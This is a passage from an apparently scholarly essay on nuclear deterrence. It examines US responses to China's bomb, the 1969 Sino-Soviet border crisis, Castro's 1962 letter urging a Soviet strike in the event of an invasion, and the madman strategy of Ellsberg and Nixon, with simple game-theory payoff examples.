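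At least one Soviet source encouraged this view. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, describes an item in the CIA's daily bulletin for 2 March 1963 that relayed a statement apparently made by a Soviet official. According to the statement, Chinese leaders believed that nuclear war would destroy capitalism and allow Chinese survivors "to build a new world". Mao had said something close to this in Moscow, but about a war imposed by the other side. The Soviet and Chinese governments were by then quarrelling bitterly, and a Soviet official had reasons to make the Chinese sound reckless.

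In the autumn of 1963, the columnist Stewart Alsop argued in the *Saturday Evening Post* that China should be kept from getting the bomb. One of his columns was called "The Madness of Mao Tse-tung". He reported that Kennedy's inner circle had agreed in principle to use any means to stop China, and he thought a "few rather small bangs" would be enough.

US officials under Kennedy had already considered using force against China's nuclear program. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later recalled Kennedy musing about an "anonymous airplane" that could destroy the Chinese facilities. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, listed ways of forcing China to accept a nuclear test ban. They included sabotage, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon on a single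 Chinese target. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, a general known for his hawkish views, advised that using overt force was unrealistic. He thought strikes would be far more likely to work if the Soviet Union approved of them.

That September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington and proposed landing commandos at China's nuclear sites. Kennedy, who had approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba two years before, asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. The attack needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

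The American officials planning these attacks wrongly believed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, in northern China. Baotou had no such reactor, and the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the Americans had photographed but thought was years from being ready. A raid on Baotou alone would have barely delayed the bomb, and would have convinced Mao that the Americans meant to attack him.

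### Who expected a cautious China

Some analysts inside the government thought the alarm was overdone. Researchers at RAND expected a nuclear-armed China to stay "cautious and rational". The State Department's intelligence bureau expected it to avoid rash military action because it was weak and feared nuclear retaliation. But a 1962 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon contractor, warned that China might escalate a conflict to nuclear war. In October 1964 a Pentagon office forecast that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might put 100 million American lives at risk.

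In July 1963 the CIA and other US intelligence agencies estimated that China's leaders would probably react rationally to having a bomb, but did not exclude "radical new external courses". Richard Ewing, a State Department official, wanted to cut the caveat. He thought the agencies had included it so that they could later say they had warned everyone.

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, made the fullest case for Chinese prudence in a study of about 100 pages that circulated in October 1963. He argued that because American bombers and missiles could reach China, and China could not hit back at the United States, any major Chinese aggression would risk an American attack on the new nuclear force or on much else. Johnson concluded that the Chinese wanted a bomb mainly to deter an attack on their own territory, and were "exceedingly unlikely" to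 use it first unless someone was seriously attacking the mainland.

He did expect them to use limited military pressure from time to time to test how firmly the United States would defend its friends, and he thought some of their neighbours might accommodate them out of fear. He proposed reassuring those neighbours and keeping enough conventional forces nearby to respond without nuclear weapons.

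In April 1964 Johnson assessed the idea of attacking China's nuclear sites. An attack might remove a reason for India and Japan to build bombs. But it might also miss some of the sites, would delay the programme by perhaps only four or five years, and could lead China to retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He judged the threat too small to justify these risks, except in response to major Chinese aggression.

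Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb* includes a December 1964 dissent by George Rathjens of the arms control agency. Rathjens thought that Johnson had given too little weight to discouraging other countries from building bombs. He also argued, assuming the worst case, that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. This might be right, and it would explain how a few Chinese bombs could deter the Americans, but it gives no reason to think that Mao would use them.

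Kennedy hoped that the Soviets would help him stop China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev would do neither, and told Harriman that a bomb would make Beijing "more restrained" because countries without the weapons always shouted loudest.

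It was a shrewd remark, though Khrushchev had other reasons for making it. A Chinese delegation had just broken off talks in Moscow, and agreeing with the Americans to attack a fellow Communist state would have ruined him among Communists abroad. (His government's own estimate of the danger looked less relaxed in March, when the official in the CIA bulletin claimed that Moscow had taken "extraordinary measures" to talk the Chinese out of their views on nuclear war.)

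Kennedy probably never read Johnson's study, but Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded him in November 1963, received summaries of it. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting the Chinese test go ahead rather than launching an unprovoked attack, and he agreed. They also proposed another approach to the Soviets, whose ambassador again showed no interest. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October and promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

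Burr and Richelson conclude that the officials who predicted Chinese caution were far more accurate than Kennedy. That looks right for the next few years, at least in China's dealings with the United States. But Robert Johnson's prediction depended on the Chinese understanding how vulnerable they were and acting accordingly. By 1969 they were worried about the Soviet Union, also a nuclear superpower, and that year they attacked Soviet troops.

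### The ambush on Zhenbao Island

China and the Soviet Union were allies in 1957, but by the mid-1960s they were enemies with a long, disputed border. The Soviets increased their forces there from 14 divisions in 1965 to around 30 in 1969 and brought in nuclear missiles with a range of 500 miles. In August 1968 they invaded Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. Chinese leaders thought China might be next.

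According to Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), a study for the US Defense Department, Mao approved a plan in February 1969 for an attack on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. During the night of 1 March, about 300 Chinese soldiers crossed to the island and hid in foxholes. The next morning, a group of 20 to 30 marched openly towards it, shouting slogans. When Soviet border guards came to order them off, the front row, who seemed unarmed, stepped aside, and the row behind opened fire.

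Mao wanted to teach the Soviets a lesson and so prevent a larger attack. His commanders had orders to fight quickly, avoid getting entangled and withdraw. "We are fighting a local border war," Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told one of them, adding that China did not want to expand it. But the Soviets thought that a country willing to attack a much stronger opponent might do anything. On 15 March they probably started a second battle on the island, using at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers and a new rocket launcher. Mao reportedly told his army to stop fighting.

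China had fewer than ten nuclear missiles, all vulnerable, and Mao had said the year before that it could hardly count as a nuclear power. Gerson finds no sign that the nuclear balance affected his decision to attack. Some Russians thought it did, and one historian argues that the bomb made Mao bold because he expected it to prevent retaliation. Gerson's reading fits better with how little faith Mao had in his arsenal, but it is still awkward for Waltz's view that leaders take great care around nuclear states. Mao knew what a nuclear weapon could do, but he did not think that killing some border guards would provoke a nuclear attack.

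### Threats that China ignored, then believed

After the second battle, the Soviets offered talks while hinting at nuclear attack. Their leaders left the threat to newspapers and radio, never making it in person, and then denied it. The table gives the main steps, following Gerson.

| 1969 | Soviet pressure | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Broadcasts in Mandarin describe nuclear rockets of "practically unlimited" range | Zhou calls Soviet moves "an empty show of strength" |
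| 21 March to 11 April | Premier Alexei Kosygin tries to telephone; two notes propose border talks | An operator refuses to connect the call; officials tell the Soviets to "calm down a little" |
| June | Bombers move east and practise attacks on Chinese nuclear sites | In July four senior marshals judge a major war unlikely |
| 13 August | Troops ambush and kill 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang | Mao begins to reconsider the danger of a major war |
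| 27 August | The CIA director tells reporters that the Soviets have asked other governments about a strike on China's nuclear sites | Orders go out that day for air-raid shelters and evacuation plans |

Between March and August, Mao's estimate of the chance that the Soviets would use nuclear weapons rose, although their nuclear capability barely changed. The ambush in Xinjiang showed that they were willing to keep killing Chinese soldiers for reasons other than immediate revenge. The disclosure by Richard Helms, the CIA director, mattered more in Gerson's view, because governments do not usually consult others about an attack they do not intend to make. Helms did not mention that a Soviet diplomat had also asked a State Department official, at a lunch in Washington on 18 August, what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.

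On 10 September Mao agreed to a meeting, and the next day Kosygin flew to Beijing and talked to Zhou at the airport. Gerson calls this a rare case of successful nuclear compellence, and the timing supports him. But the Soviets did not gain much. Mao had already told Zhou in March to prepare for negotiations, and in May the Chinese had offered talks on terms they knew the Soviets would reject. The threats brought China into talks, but the two sides went on arguing for decades. The deaths in Xinjiang may have influenced China's decision to talk as much as the hints about rockets did.

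China meanwhile tried to deter the Soviets without relying on its nuclear weapons. At the airport Zhou told Kosygin that if the Soviets bombed Chinese nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and "would fight to the bitter end". Chinese statements repeatedly mentioned the country's 700 million people. The Soviet defector Arkady Shevchenko later described the Soviet leadership's "nightmare vision of invasion by millions of Chinese". He also recalled the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, arguing for a massive nuclear attack and another senior officer warning that it would mean world war.

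Gerson doubts that the Soviet leadership ever seriously considered a nuclear strike. If he is right, China's threat may have deterred nothing, because the Soviets were using nuclear threats to bring about talks and probably did not intend to attack.

### Fear without an attack

Agreeing to talk did not make the Chinese leaders feel safer. Before Kosygin landed, some of them suspected that his plane was full of commandos, a trick the Soviets had used in Czechoslovakia the year before. After he left, they went through the minutes and noticed that he had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior officials had met him when he got home. Mao and Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, concluded that the visit had been a smokescreen, like Japan's diplomacy before Pearl Harbor.

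Lin then expected an attack on 1 October, China's national day. He had aircraft dispersed and obstacles put on runways around Beijing, and wanted to drain a reservoir in case the Soviets bombed its dam. Zhou stopped him because draining it would have flooded dozens of communities downstream. When 1 October passed quietly, the leaders took this as a sign that the attack was still coming. They focused on the arrival of the Soviet negotiators, due in Beijing for talks on 20 October, and worried that their plane might be carrying nuclear weapons.

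Mao said that "one atom bomb would kill many" if the whole leadership stayed in one city. He left for Wuhan and Lin for Suzhou, while other leaders went to hardened shelters in western Beijing. On 18 October, without first getting Mao's approval, Lin urgently ordered the armed forces to disperse their heavy weapons and the missile force to prepare for launch. According to Gerson, this is the only time that China has put its nuclear weapons on full alert. Lin's order included a type of missile that was not yet operational, so he seems not to have known exactly what he was alerting. He did insist that only Mao could approve a launch. Lin refused to sleep until the Soviet plane landed, which it did without incident.

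Gerson uses this episode to argue that too much fear can be as dangerous as too little. The Soviets might have detected the alert, mistaken it for preparations to attack, and struck first. The attack condition leads to the same conclusion. If a leadership is convinced that bombs will fall on Sunday whatever it does, its S has collapsed, and it no longer has much to lose by acting on Saturday. Soviet threats had made Mao careful on the border, but they had also brought his government closer to the point where deterrence stops working.

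The Chinese leaders wanted to survive and do not seem to have lost sight of that aim. Most of what they did in October served it. The problem was their beliefs. After two predicted attacks failed to happen, they predicted a later one instead of becoming less suspicious.

### Belief, bluff or morale

If Mao had been indifferent to nuclear destruction, the events of August should have made little difference to him, because in the attack condition a rise in p from 1% to 50% has little effect when C is close to zero. But he changed course as soon as he thought the danger was real. The ambush in March is therefore weak evidence that he was willing to risk nuclear war, since he did not think at the time that he was risking one.

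Mao's precautions in 1969 do not show how much he minded other people's deaths. He protected himself by leaving for Wuhan. Shelters and evacuation plans protected the population, but a government that planned to rely on its people in a long war also needed them alive. A ruler can be careless with millions of lives and still want to keep his own life and power. Nuclear weapons threaten both, which is why Waltz did not need to assume that rulers are humane.

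Mao could have been sincere in his 1957 Moscow speech and still have feared an attack in 1969. In the speech he imagined a world war in which his side, backed by the Soviet arsenal, would survive and win, and the deaths would at least lead to a socialist world. In 1969 the Soviet Union was the likely attacker, and China would have suffered alone without weakening imperialism.

There is also a case that Mao was bluffing. A government without nuclear weapons has reason to say that it does not fear them, because the claim makes threats against it look useless. Mao cared enough about such threats to build a bomb. Burr quotes him telling the Politburo in April 1956, "If we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing." But if the speech was a madman strategy, an attempt to seem indifferent to the losses, his allies were an odd audience for it. He also said that he had made the same argument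 to Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, who was not an opponent either.

Mao's own account of his bluffs is weak evidence of what he intended. In July 1964 he told Japanese visitors that Russia had taken large areas of Chinese territory, and Khrushchev responded by hinting at nuclear weapons. Mao later said he was only "firing a few blank shots" to improve his position in the border talks. Gerson distrusts this explanation because the talks collapsed and Mao had a habit of presenting blunders as cunning. Mao also called Khrushchev's hint a blank, but at the same time he was asking foreign visitors whether the Soviets might really start a war.

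Morale-building best explains Mao's remark about surviving nuclear war. He made it while arguing that people matter more than steel, as he had been telling Chinese soldiers since before anyone had an atomic bomb. In 1966 the army's newspaper still described courage and sacrifice as a "moral atom bomb". Mao probably also believed a milder version of the remark, that a country as large and rural as China could survive a nuclear attack and go on fighting. Zhou's warning to Kosygin relied on the Soviets believing this too.

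In June 1969, three months after the ambush, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reminded an international Communist conference of the "startling lightness and cynicism" with which Mao had talked about the death of half of mankind. Soviet leaders already feared that the Chinese had become unpredictable, and Mao's reputation for not minding a nuclear war gave them one more reason to think that only a drastic threat would get his attention. Mao is unlikely to have intended his speech to have this effect.

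## Fidel Castro's letter to Khrushchev in October 1962

Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, wrote to Khrushchev about nuclear war in the early hours of 27 October 1962, when he thought an American attack was at most three days away. Mao had talked about nuclear war in general terms, to an audience of allies, but Castro told Khrushchev what the Soviet Union should do if the Americans invaded Cuba. He later said he had expected Cuba to be destroyed. His letters survive, along with Khrushchev's replies and the Soviet ambassador's telegrams, so his reasoning is unusually easy to follow.

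### Why Cuba had the missiles

In April 1961 a US-organised force of Cuban exiles tried to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and failed. In May 1962 a Soviet marshal, Sergei Biryuzov, asked Castro what would prevent another invasion. Castro answered that the Americans would stay away if they knew that attacking Cuba meant war with the Soviet Union. Biryuzov then offered him nuclear missiles.

At a conference in Havana thirty years later, Castro said that he would have refused the missiles if they had been only for Cuba's defence, because they made the country look like a Soviet base (*Castro Addresses Conference*, 1992). He accepted them to strengthen the socialist bloc. He reasoned that since Cuba expected other socialist countries to go to war for it, it had no right to refuse the missiles because of the danger to itself. He also believed, like most people at the time, that the Soviet Union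 had many more missiles than it did.

Castro urged Khrushchev in August to announce the deployment, according to *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, a dwkcommentaries blog post that quotes at length from the published record of the conference. Khrushchev preferred secrecy, although the missiles could not deter an invasion while the Americans did not know about them. Up to this point, Castro had reasoned much as a deterrence theorist would.

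### The night of 26 October

Kennedy announced on 22 October that the United States had found the missiles, and he ordered a naval blockade. The next day Khrushchev wrote to Castro that Soviet forces in Cuba had orders to be completely ready for combat. Castro took this to mean that Moscow had decided to fight. On 24 October he mobilised Cuba's entire reserve of fifty anti-aircraft batteries to support the Soviet positions.

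Castro visited the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, on the night of 26 October 1962. Alekseev's *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee* (1962) reports that Cuba's president rang at two in the morning to say that Castro was on his way. Castro stayed until seven, redictating a letter to Khrushchev dozens of times. He estimated a 5% chance that the Americans would not attack.

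Alekseev found the phrases so intricate that he asked Castro outright whether he wanted a first nuclear strike. Castro said that he did not want to put it directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviets should not wait for an American first strike and should "erase them from the face of the earth".

Castro's final text, which the Kennedy Library publishes as *Fidel Castro's Letter* (1962), was more careful. Castro predicted an attack within 24 to 72 hours, most probably an air attack on particular targets. He thought a full invasion was possible but less likely, and his nuclear advice concerned only that case. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike it first with nuclear weapons, and "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever". He called this legitimate self-defence, however terrible.

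### A first strike or a response

In his letter, Castro proposed a nuclear first strike in response to a conventional invasion of Cuba. He and Khrushchev argued past each other about it for years, with Khrushchev emphasising the first strike and Castro the invasion that would prompt it.

On 28 October Khrushchev, without consulting Castro, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. In his letter of 30 October, one of four reprinted in Castro and Khrushchev's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), he told Castro that "you proposed that we be the first to carry out a nuclear strike". He said this would have started a world war in which Cuba would have burned first. He added that "we struggle against imperialism, not in order to die", but to win with as few losses as possible.

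Khrushchev nevertheless understood the condition Castro had set. On the same day he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that Castro wanted the Soviets to fire if the United States attacked Cuba, and that "we were completely aghast". The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, includes minutes of the meeting in its collection *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). In the memoirs he later dictated, Khrushchev omitted the condition and said Castro simply wanted a pre-emptive strike to save the missiles. The minutes are better evidence because they record what Khrushchev said within days of reading the letter.

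Castro protested as soon as he read Khrushchev's reply. Alekseev relayed Castro's complaint in his *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962). Castro said that either Khrushchev had misunderstood or the translation was wrong, and that he had meant a strike only if the Americans attacked Cuba and Soviet soldiers were dying alongside Cubans. Alekseev answered that Moscow had understood this, but that even then one could not use nuclear weapons "merely mechanically" without looking for other means.

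Castro then asked to compare the Russian translation with his own drafts, and Alekseev reported that he could see it was correct. But in 1992 Alekseev said that he and his colleague had not mastered Spanish perfectly, and that a better translation might have worried Khrushchev less.

The Russian copy, available in English as *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), differs slightly. It refers more mildly to the right moment for "considering the elimination of such a danger". But it sets that moment at the start of "an attack on Cuba", whereas in the Kennedy Library's text the moment comes if the Americans manage to carry out an invasion. A reader in Moscow could have thought that an air strike would be enough of an attack. Some of these differences may come from the English translators, and Castro's spoken answer to Alekseev was blunter than either version.

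The dispute resumed in 1990, when Khrushchev's memoirs appeared in the West and Cuba published the letters in reply. The Los Angeles Times' *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in ’62* and the Deseret News' *Letter Shows Castro Opposed Pre-emptive Strike Against U.S* (1990) describe the same letter in opposite ways. The first headline is more accurate, because nothing in the letter opposes a pre-emptive strike, but the headline omits that Castro was writing about what to do if the United States invaded Cuba.

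### What Castro said he expected

In his written answer to Khrushchev, dated 31 October, Castro said the Cubans had known that a nuclear war would annihilate them, and that this "didn't prompt us to ask you to yield". He also defended his advice, arguing that nuclear weapons were so destructive and so fast that whoever used them first would have a great advantage, and that a country that had already been attacked should not let the aggressor decide whether to use them first.

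Castro did not change his account much afterwards. In a closed session of his party's Central Committee, he was still complaining of Soviet "insinuations" that Cuba had advised an attack on the United States (Castro, 1968, *Fragments of the Intervention of Commander-in-Chief Fidel Castro at the Plenary Session*).

In January 1992 Castro met Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defence secretary, at the Havana conference. McNamara learned there that 162 nuclear warheads had been in Cuba, including about 90 tactical ones for use against nearby troops or ships. In *Robert McNamara reflects on the Cuban missile crisis* (2003), he recalled asking Castro to stop the meeting because he thought the interpreter had made a mistake.

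According to an article on History News Network, when McNamara then asked Castro about the warheads, Castro said he had known about them, had recommended using them, and had expected Cuba's total destruction. This fits his earlier denials if the advice applied only to an invasion. He told the conference that the Cubans had been certain an invasion would lead to nuclear war, and that everyone was resigned to the idea that "we would disappear".

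### Despair or extreme preferences

Castro's certainty matters a great deal in the attack condition. Suppose he assigns a value of −1,000 to the destruction of Cuba and 10 to the advantage of a Soviet first strike, because the socialist bloc would suffer less than if it waited. A strike would certainly bring retaliation, so it is worth 10 − 1,000 = −990. The value of holding back, S, depends on how likely nuclear war is to follow an invasion anyway. If the chance is 50%, S is −500 and a leader should hold back. If it is 100%, S is −1,000 and striking is slightly better. The two options have equal value at 99%.

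Castro did not ask for a strike that night because, until the Americans invaded, holding back might still save Cuba. Someone who valued his country's survival as much as anyone could also have advised a strike in the event of an invasion, if he was sure that Cuba would then be finished. We cannot infer from this kind of despair how much a leader cares about the outcome, because it is only a belief about what will happen.

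The calculation leaves out the harm of occupation. A leader whose preferences were so extreme that he thought occupation as bad as annihilation would put S at −1,000 whatever the chance of nuclear war, and he would favour a strike even if he thought it could be avoided.

There is some evidence that Castro would have accepted annihilation rather than give up the missiles. The Soviets could have ended the danger by removing them, but Castro told Khrushchev that he would not have asked for this even to avoid annihilation. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, went to Havana in November to calm him and was taken aback by the Cubans' professed willingness to "die beautifully". By then Kennedy had promised not to invade, but Castro still ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft, because he thought that letting them pass was demoralising the army.

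However, Castro's letter also said that he would hope for peace until the last moment. On 28 October he agreed to hold his fire while negotiations lasted, and three days later he spoke well of a Brazilian offer to mediate. Even his November order to fire was deliberate, since he warned Mikoyan first and asked the Soviets to move their anti-aircraft missiles so that the Americans would not destroy them.

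Castro's advice followed from beliefs that were not absurd, though Alekseev blamed much of the trouble on his "excessively sensitive" character. Khrushchev told Castro that his alarm was "totally justified". A review of Soviet documents by the National Security Archive (2013) concludes that Soviet forces would in all likelihood have used tactical nuclear weapons if American troops had landed. Castro probably exaggerated what a Soviet strike could achieve, since he overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

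The best reading is that despair explains Castro's advice about an invasion, and that his unusual willingness to risk destruction explains why he preferred to remain under threat of invasion rather than give up the missiles. Neither makes him irrational in the economist's sense.

Castro was advising Khrushchev, however, and had no power to launch anything. He said in 1992 that he had wanted to encourage Khrushchev, and the historians who published the conference record think that he feared Soviet weakness. A letter meant to stiffen an ally may recommend more than its writer would do himself. (If that was the aim, it backfired, since the letter helped convince Khrushchev that the crisis had to end quickly.)

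### Threatening a regime that thinks it is doomed

The American threat to invade had opposite effects on the two allies. Khrushchev gave up the missiles and kept his country and his power, but Castro did not think giving them up would make Cuba safe. Alekseev reported that Castro expected one concession to lead to others and had no doubt that the Americans would look for a new pretext. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which one side cannot convince the other that giving in will bring lasting peace.

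A regime in this position is hard to deter because it expects to be punished whether or not it attacks, and a heavier punishment makes no difference if it already expects to be wiped out. The remaining option is to raise S, which Kennedy tried to do by promising not to invade Cuba. Castro distrusted the promise, and Khrushchev told him he was right to, but still relied on it as grounds for withdrawing the missiles.

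Such a regime is most dangerous once an invasion has begun or looks certain. Waltz argued that no country would push a nuclear-armed enemy to decisive defeat, but in 1962 the Americans could have done so by accident. Their planners assumed that there were warheads for the long-range missiles but discounted the possibility of tactical ones. Troops sent to remove the nuclear threat would have faced unexpected tactical nuclear weapons.

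Destruction is rarely as certain as it seemed to Castro that night. A leader may hope for exile or a negotiated surrender, and the officers who would have to carry out a launch may want to live even if he does not. An attacker therefore has reason to leave an enemy a way out, and a public promise to destroy the regime tends to remove these hopes.

### Who controlled the warheads

Castro could recommend a nuclear strike but not carry one out, because Soviet troops held all the warheads. By 27 October, the Soviet missile division had all 24 of its launchers ready to fire the longer-range missiles that threatened American cities. As far as the National Security Archive can tell, though, Soviet commanders in Cuba could not launch those missiles without codes from Moscow.

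Moscow's control over the 98 tactical warheads was weaker. Eighty were for cruise missiles, twelve for short-range rockets and six for bombers. Local commanders could physically fire them, and by 27 October some of the cruise missiles were within range of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. According to History News Network, Cubans provided logistical help in moving them there.

Historians disagree about whether Soviet commanders in Cuba had permission to use their tactical nuclear weapons. In September the defence ministry drafted an order letting them do so against an American attack if they lost contact with Moscow, but the minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. Anatoly Gribkov, a general who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given the same instruction orally, and other veterans agreed. *Warsaw Pact*, an article on Soviet command arrangements, argues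 that General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces there, had no such authority during the crisis. His men stored the warheads apart from the missiles, and two cables had forbidden their use.

On 27 October, a third cable, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Malinovsky, 1962), "categorically" prohibited any nuclear use without orders from Moscow. PAVLOV was Pliyev's code name. Whatever Pliyev's formal authority, the repeated orders suggest that Moscow worried about what its officers might do. During a landing, with communications cut, obedience to a cable would have been the main safeguard.

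Castro could also have brought on that situation without using a nuclear warhead. He commanded Cuba's anti-aircraft batteries, and their crews had orders to shoot. If they had brought down enough American aircraft, Kennedy might have ordered the attack that Castro feared.

In November Cuba came close to getting nuclear weapons of its own. Kennedy and Khrushchev had not mentioned the Soviet tactical weapons in their agreement because the Americans did not know about them. Moscow planned to leave them on the island. On 8 November Mikoyan proposed training the Cubans and gradually handing over all the remaining Soviet weapons, and Moscow approved the next day. Then Castro ordered his guns to fire on American aircraft, and Cuba's representative at the United Nations received a message that "we possess tactical nuclear weapons, which we should keep".

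Mikoyan decided that the Soviet Union could not control its ally. On 22 November he told Castro that a Soviet law forbade transferring nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* notes that he had invented this law. Castro pleaded to keep the weapons and suggested hiding them in caves. Mikoyan refused, and on 1 December a cargo ship carried the last 98 warheads out of the port of Mariel.

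## The madman strategy from Nixon to Trump

Mao and Castro both alarmed other governments by seeming unconcerned about nuclear war. Neither gained much by it, since the Soviets threatened Mao's China and withdrew their warheads from Castro's Cuba. But some American strategists thought a leader could benefit from such a reputation, and Presidents Richard Nixon and Donald Trump have tried to.

### Ellsberg's blackmailer

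Machiavelli wrote that it can be wise to pretend to be mad. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave the first full modern version of the argument in a lecture in Boston in March 1959. The political scientist Roseanne McManus sets out his reasoning in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. A blackmailer leads one state and threatens war if a second state refuses his demand. War would be ruinous for both, so the second state has good reason to think he is bluffing. Ellsberg argued that the blackmailer is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad".

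He distinguished two kinds of madness that would help a blackmailer. An unpredictable blackmailer is one whom the victim thinks "at least 1% likely to do anything". A blackmailer with abnormal payoffs is consistent and predictable, but he values outcomes in ways the victim would not expect. He may not mind the costs of war, or may regard anything short of total victory as worthless.

Suppose that the victim would lose 10 by giving in, and that both the victim and the blackmailer would lose 1,000 in a war. If the blackmailer is sane, he will not start a war, so a victim who is sure of his sanity will refuse. But if the victim sees a 2% chance that he is mad enough to carry out the threat, refusing has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. That is more than the loss of 10 from giving in, so the victim does better to give in even though it is 98% sure that the threat is empty.

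Now suppose the blackmailer is calculating but has abnormal payoffs. If the victim refuses, the blackmailer would lose 20 in humiliation by backing down. An ordinary leader would accept that rather than lose 1,000 in a war. A leader who minded war a hundredth as much would lose only 10 by fighting, so he would fight. A victim who knows this expects to lose 1,000 for certain if it refuses. This blackmailer could therefore extract a concession worth almost 1,000, compared with up to 20 for the unpredictable one.

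Thomas Schelling made the related point that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in some conflicts. His examples included an anarchist fanatic and mental patients, who can get their way because others believe their threats to harm themselves. A sane person would achieve little with the same threat.

Neither Ellsberg nor Schelling recommended pretending to be mad as American policy. Ellsberg wrote in his memoirs that he had never thought the strategy would appeal to an American leader or be at all advisable, and he told McManus that he had meant to warn about America's adversaries. Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, cite a history of the period in which Schelling doubts that the strategy would work in the nuclear age. Henry Kissinger, then an academic and later Nixon's national security adviser, argued for it.

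### A small chance of madness among sane leaders

A victim who knows that madness pays will suspect that the blackmailer is pretending. Acharya and Grillo, a political scientist and an economist, worked out what happens next. In the simplest version of their model, country A can attack country B or leave it in peace. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate. If B retaliates, A can accept an armistice or escalate to total war. In one of their examples A is somewhat the stronger, which gives these payoffs:

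| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| A attacks, B surrenders | 3 | 1 |
| A attacks, B retaliates, armistice | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Total war | 0 | 0 |

If each country is certain that the other is sane, there is no war. B knows that a sane A would stop at an armistice, so B would retaliate and get 1.1 instead of 1. A can foresee this, so it leaves B alone and gets 2 instead of the 1.9 it would get by attacking.

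Suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that A is crazy, meaning that it always attacks and always escalates. If a sane A never attacked, any attack would have to come from a madman, and B would surrender at once, which would give a sane A a reason to attack. If a sane A always attacked, B would still think A 99% likely to be sane after an attack and would retaliate, so a sane A would regret attacking.

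In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, a sane A attacks about 10% of the time and B retaliates about 91% of the time. A 1% chance of madness therefore produces roughly a 10% chance of war, and in about nine out of ten of those wars both leaders are sane.

Pretending to be mad gains the sane A nothing on average. A occasionally gets 3 because B surrenders, but usually gets 1.9, for an average of 2, the same as peace. B's average payoff falls from 3 to about 2.8.

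In the full model either country might be crazy, and B can offer a settlement. A leader has a reason to act crazy to get better terms, which Acharya and Grillo call the reputation motive. Leaders also have a reason to act aggressively to deter the other side from pretending too often, which they call the defence motive. When each side thinks the other is very probably sane, a sane leader does equally well by pretending or not, as in the example above. If A is likely enough to be crazy, B makes a generous offer and a sane A does best by attacking every time. If B is likely enough to be crazy, a sane A does not attack at all.

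So the strategy's value depends largely on what the other side already believes, which a leader cannot easily control. The model also makes the strategy look better than it is, because its crazy A makes one fixed demand and the game ends once B meets it. A real leader who has just got his way by seeming mad can make another demand.

### Nixon's secret alert

Nixon gave the strategy its name. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled in a 1978 memoir that Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. The plan was to spread the word that he was obsessed with Communism, that his staff could not restrain him when he was angry, and that "he has his hand on the nuclear button". Nixon expected Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's leader, to then come to Paris within two days, begging for peace.

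In the summer of 1969 Nixon and Kissinger secretly warned North Vietnam and the Soviet Union of severe consequences if the peace talks had made no progress by 1 November. Their staff planned a large campaign of bombing and mining, but by early October Nixon had decided against it, partly because his defence secretary opposed it and the anti-war movement was growing. The Soviet Union and China were North Vietnam's main arms suppliers, and Nixon hoped the nuclear alert that followed would frighten the Soviets into pressing Hanoi to compromise. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball, who reconstructed these decisions, see the alert largely as a substitute for the offensive he had given up.

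General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent the order on 10 October. Over the next three weeks American forces cancelled training flights, put more nuclear-armed bombers on ground alert, observed periods of radio silence and watched Soviet ships more closely. Late in the month, in Operation Giant Lance, 18 nuclear-armed B-52 bombers took off from the western United States and flew circuits over the Arctic, towards the Soviet Union and back. Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert without the American public finding out. The commanders who carried it out did not know its purpose.

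Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri, who published a detailed study of the alert in 2003, found no sign that it had the effect Nixon wanted. The Soviets probably detected at least part of it but did not press Hanoi as he had hoped. The alert ended on 30 October, and two days later Nixon's deadline passed without an attack. Kimball, whom Acharya and Grillo quote, thinks madman strategies have worked for some rulers but "did not work for Nixon and Kissinger" in Vietnam.

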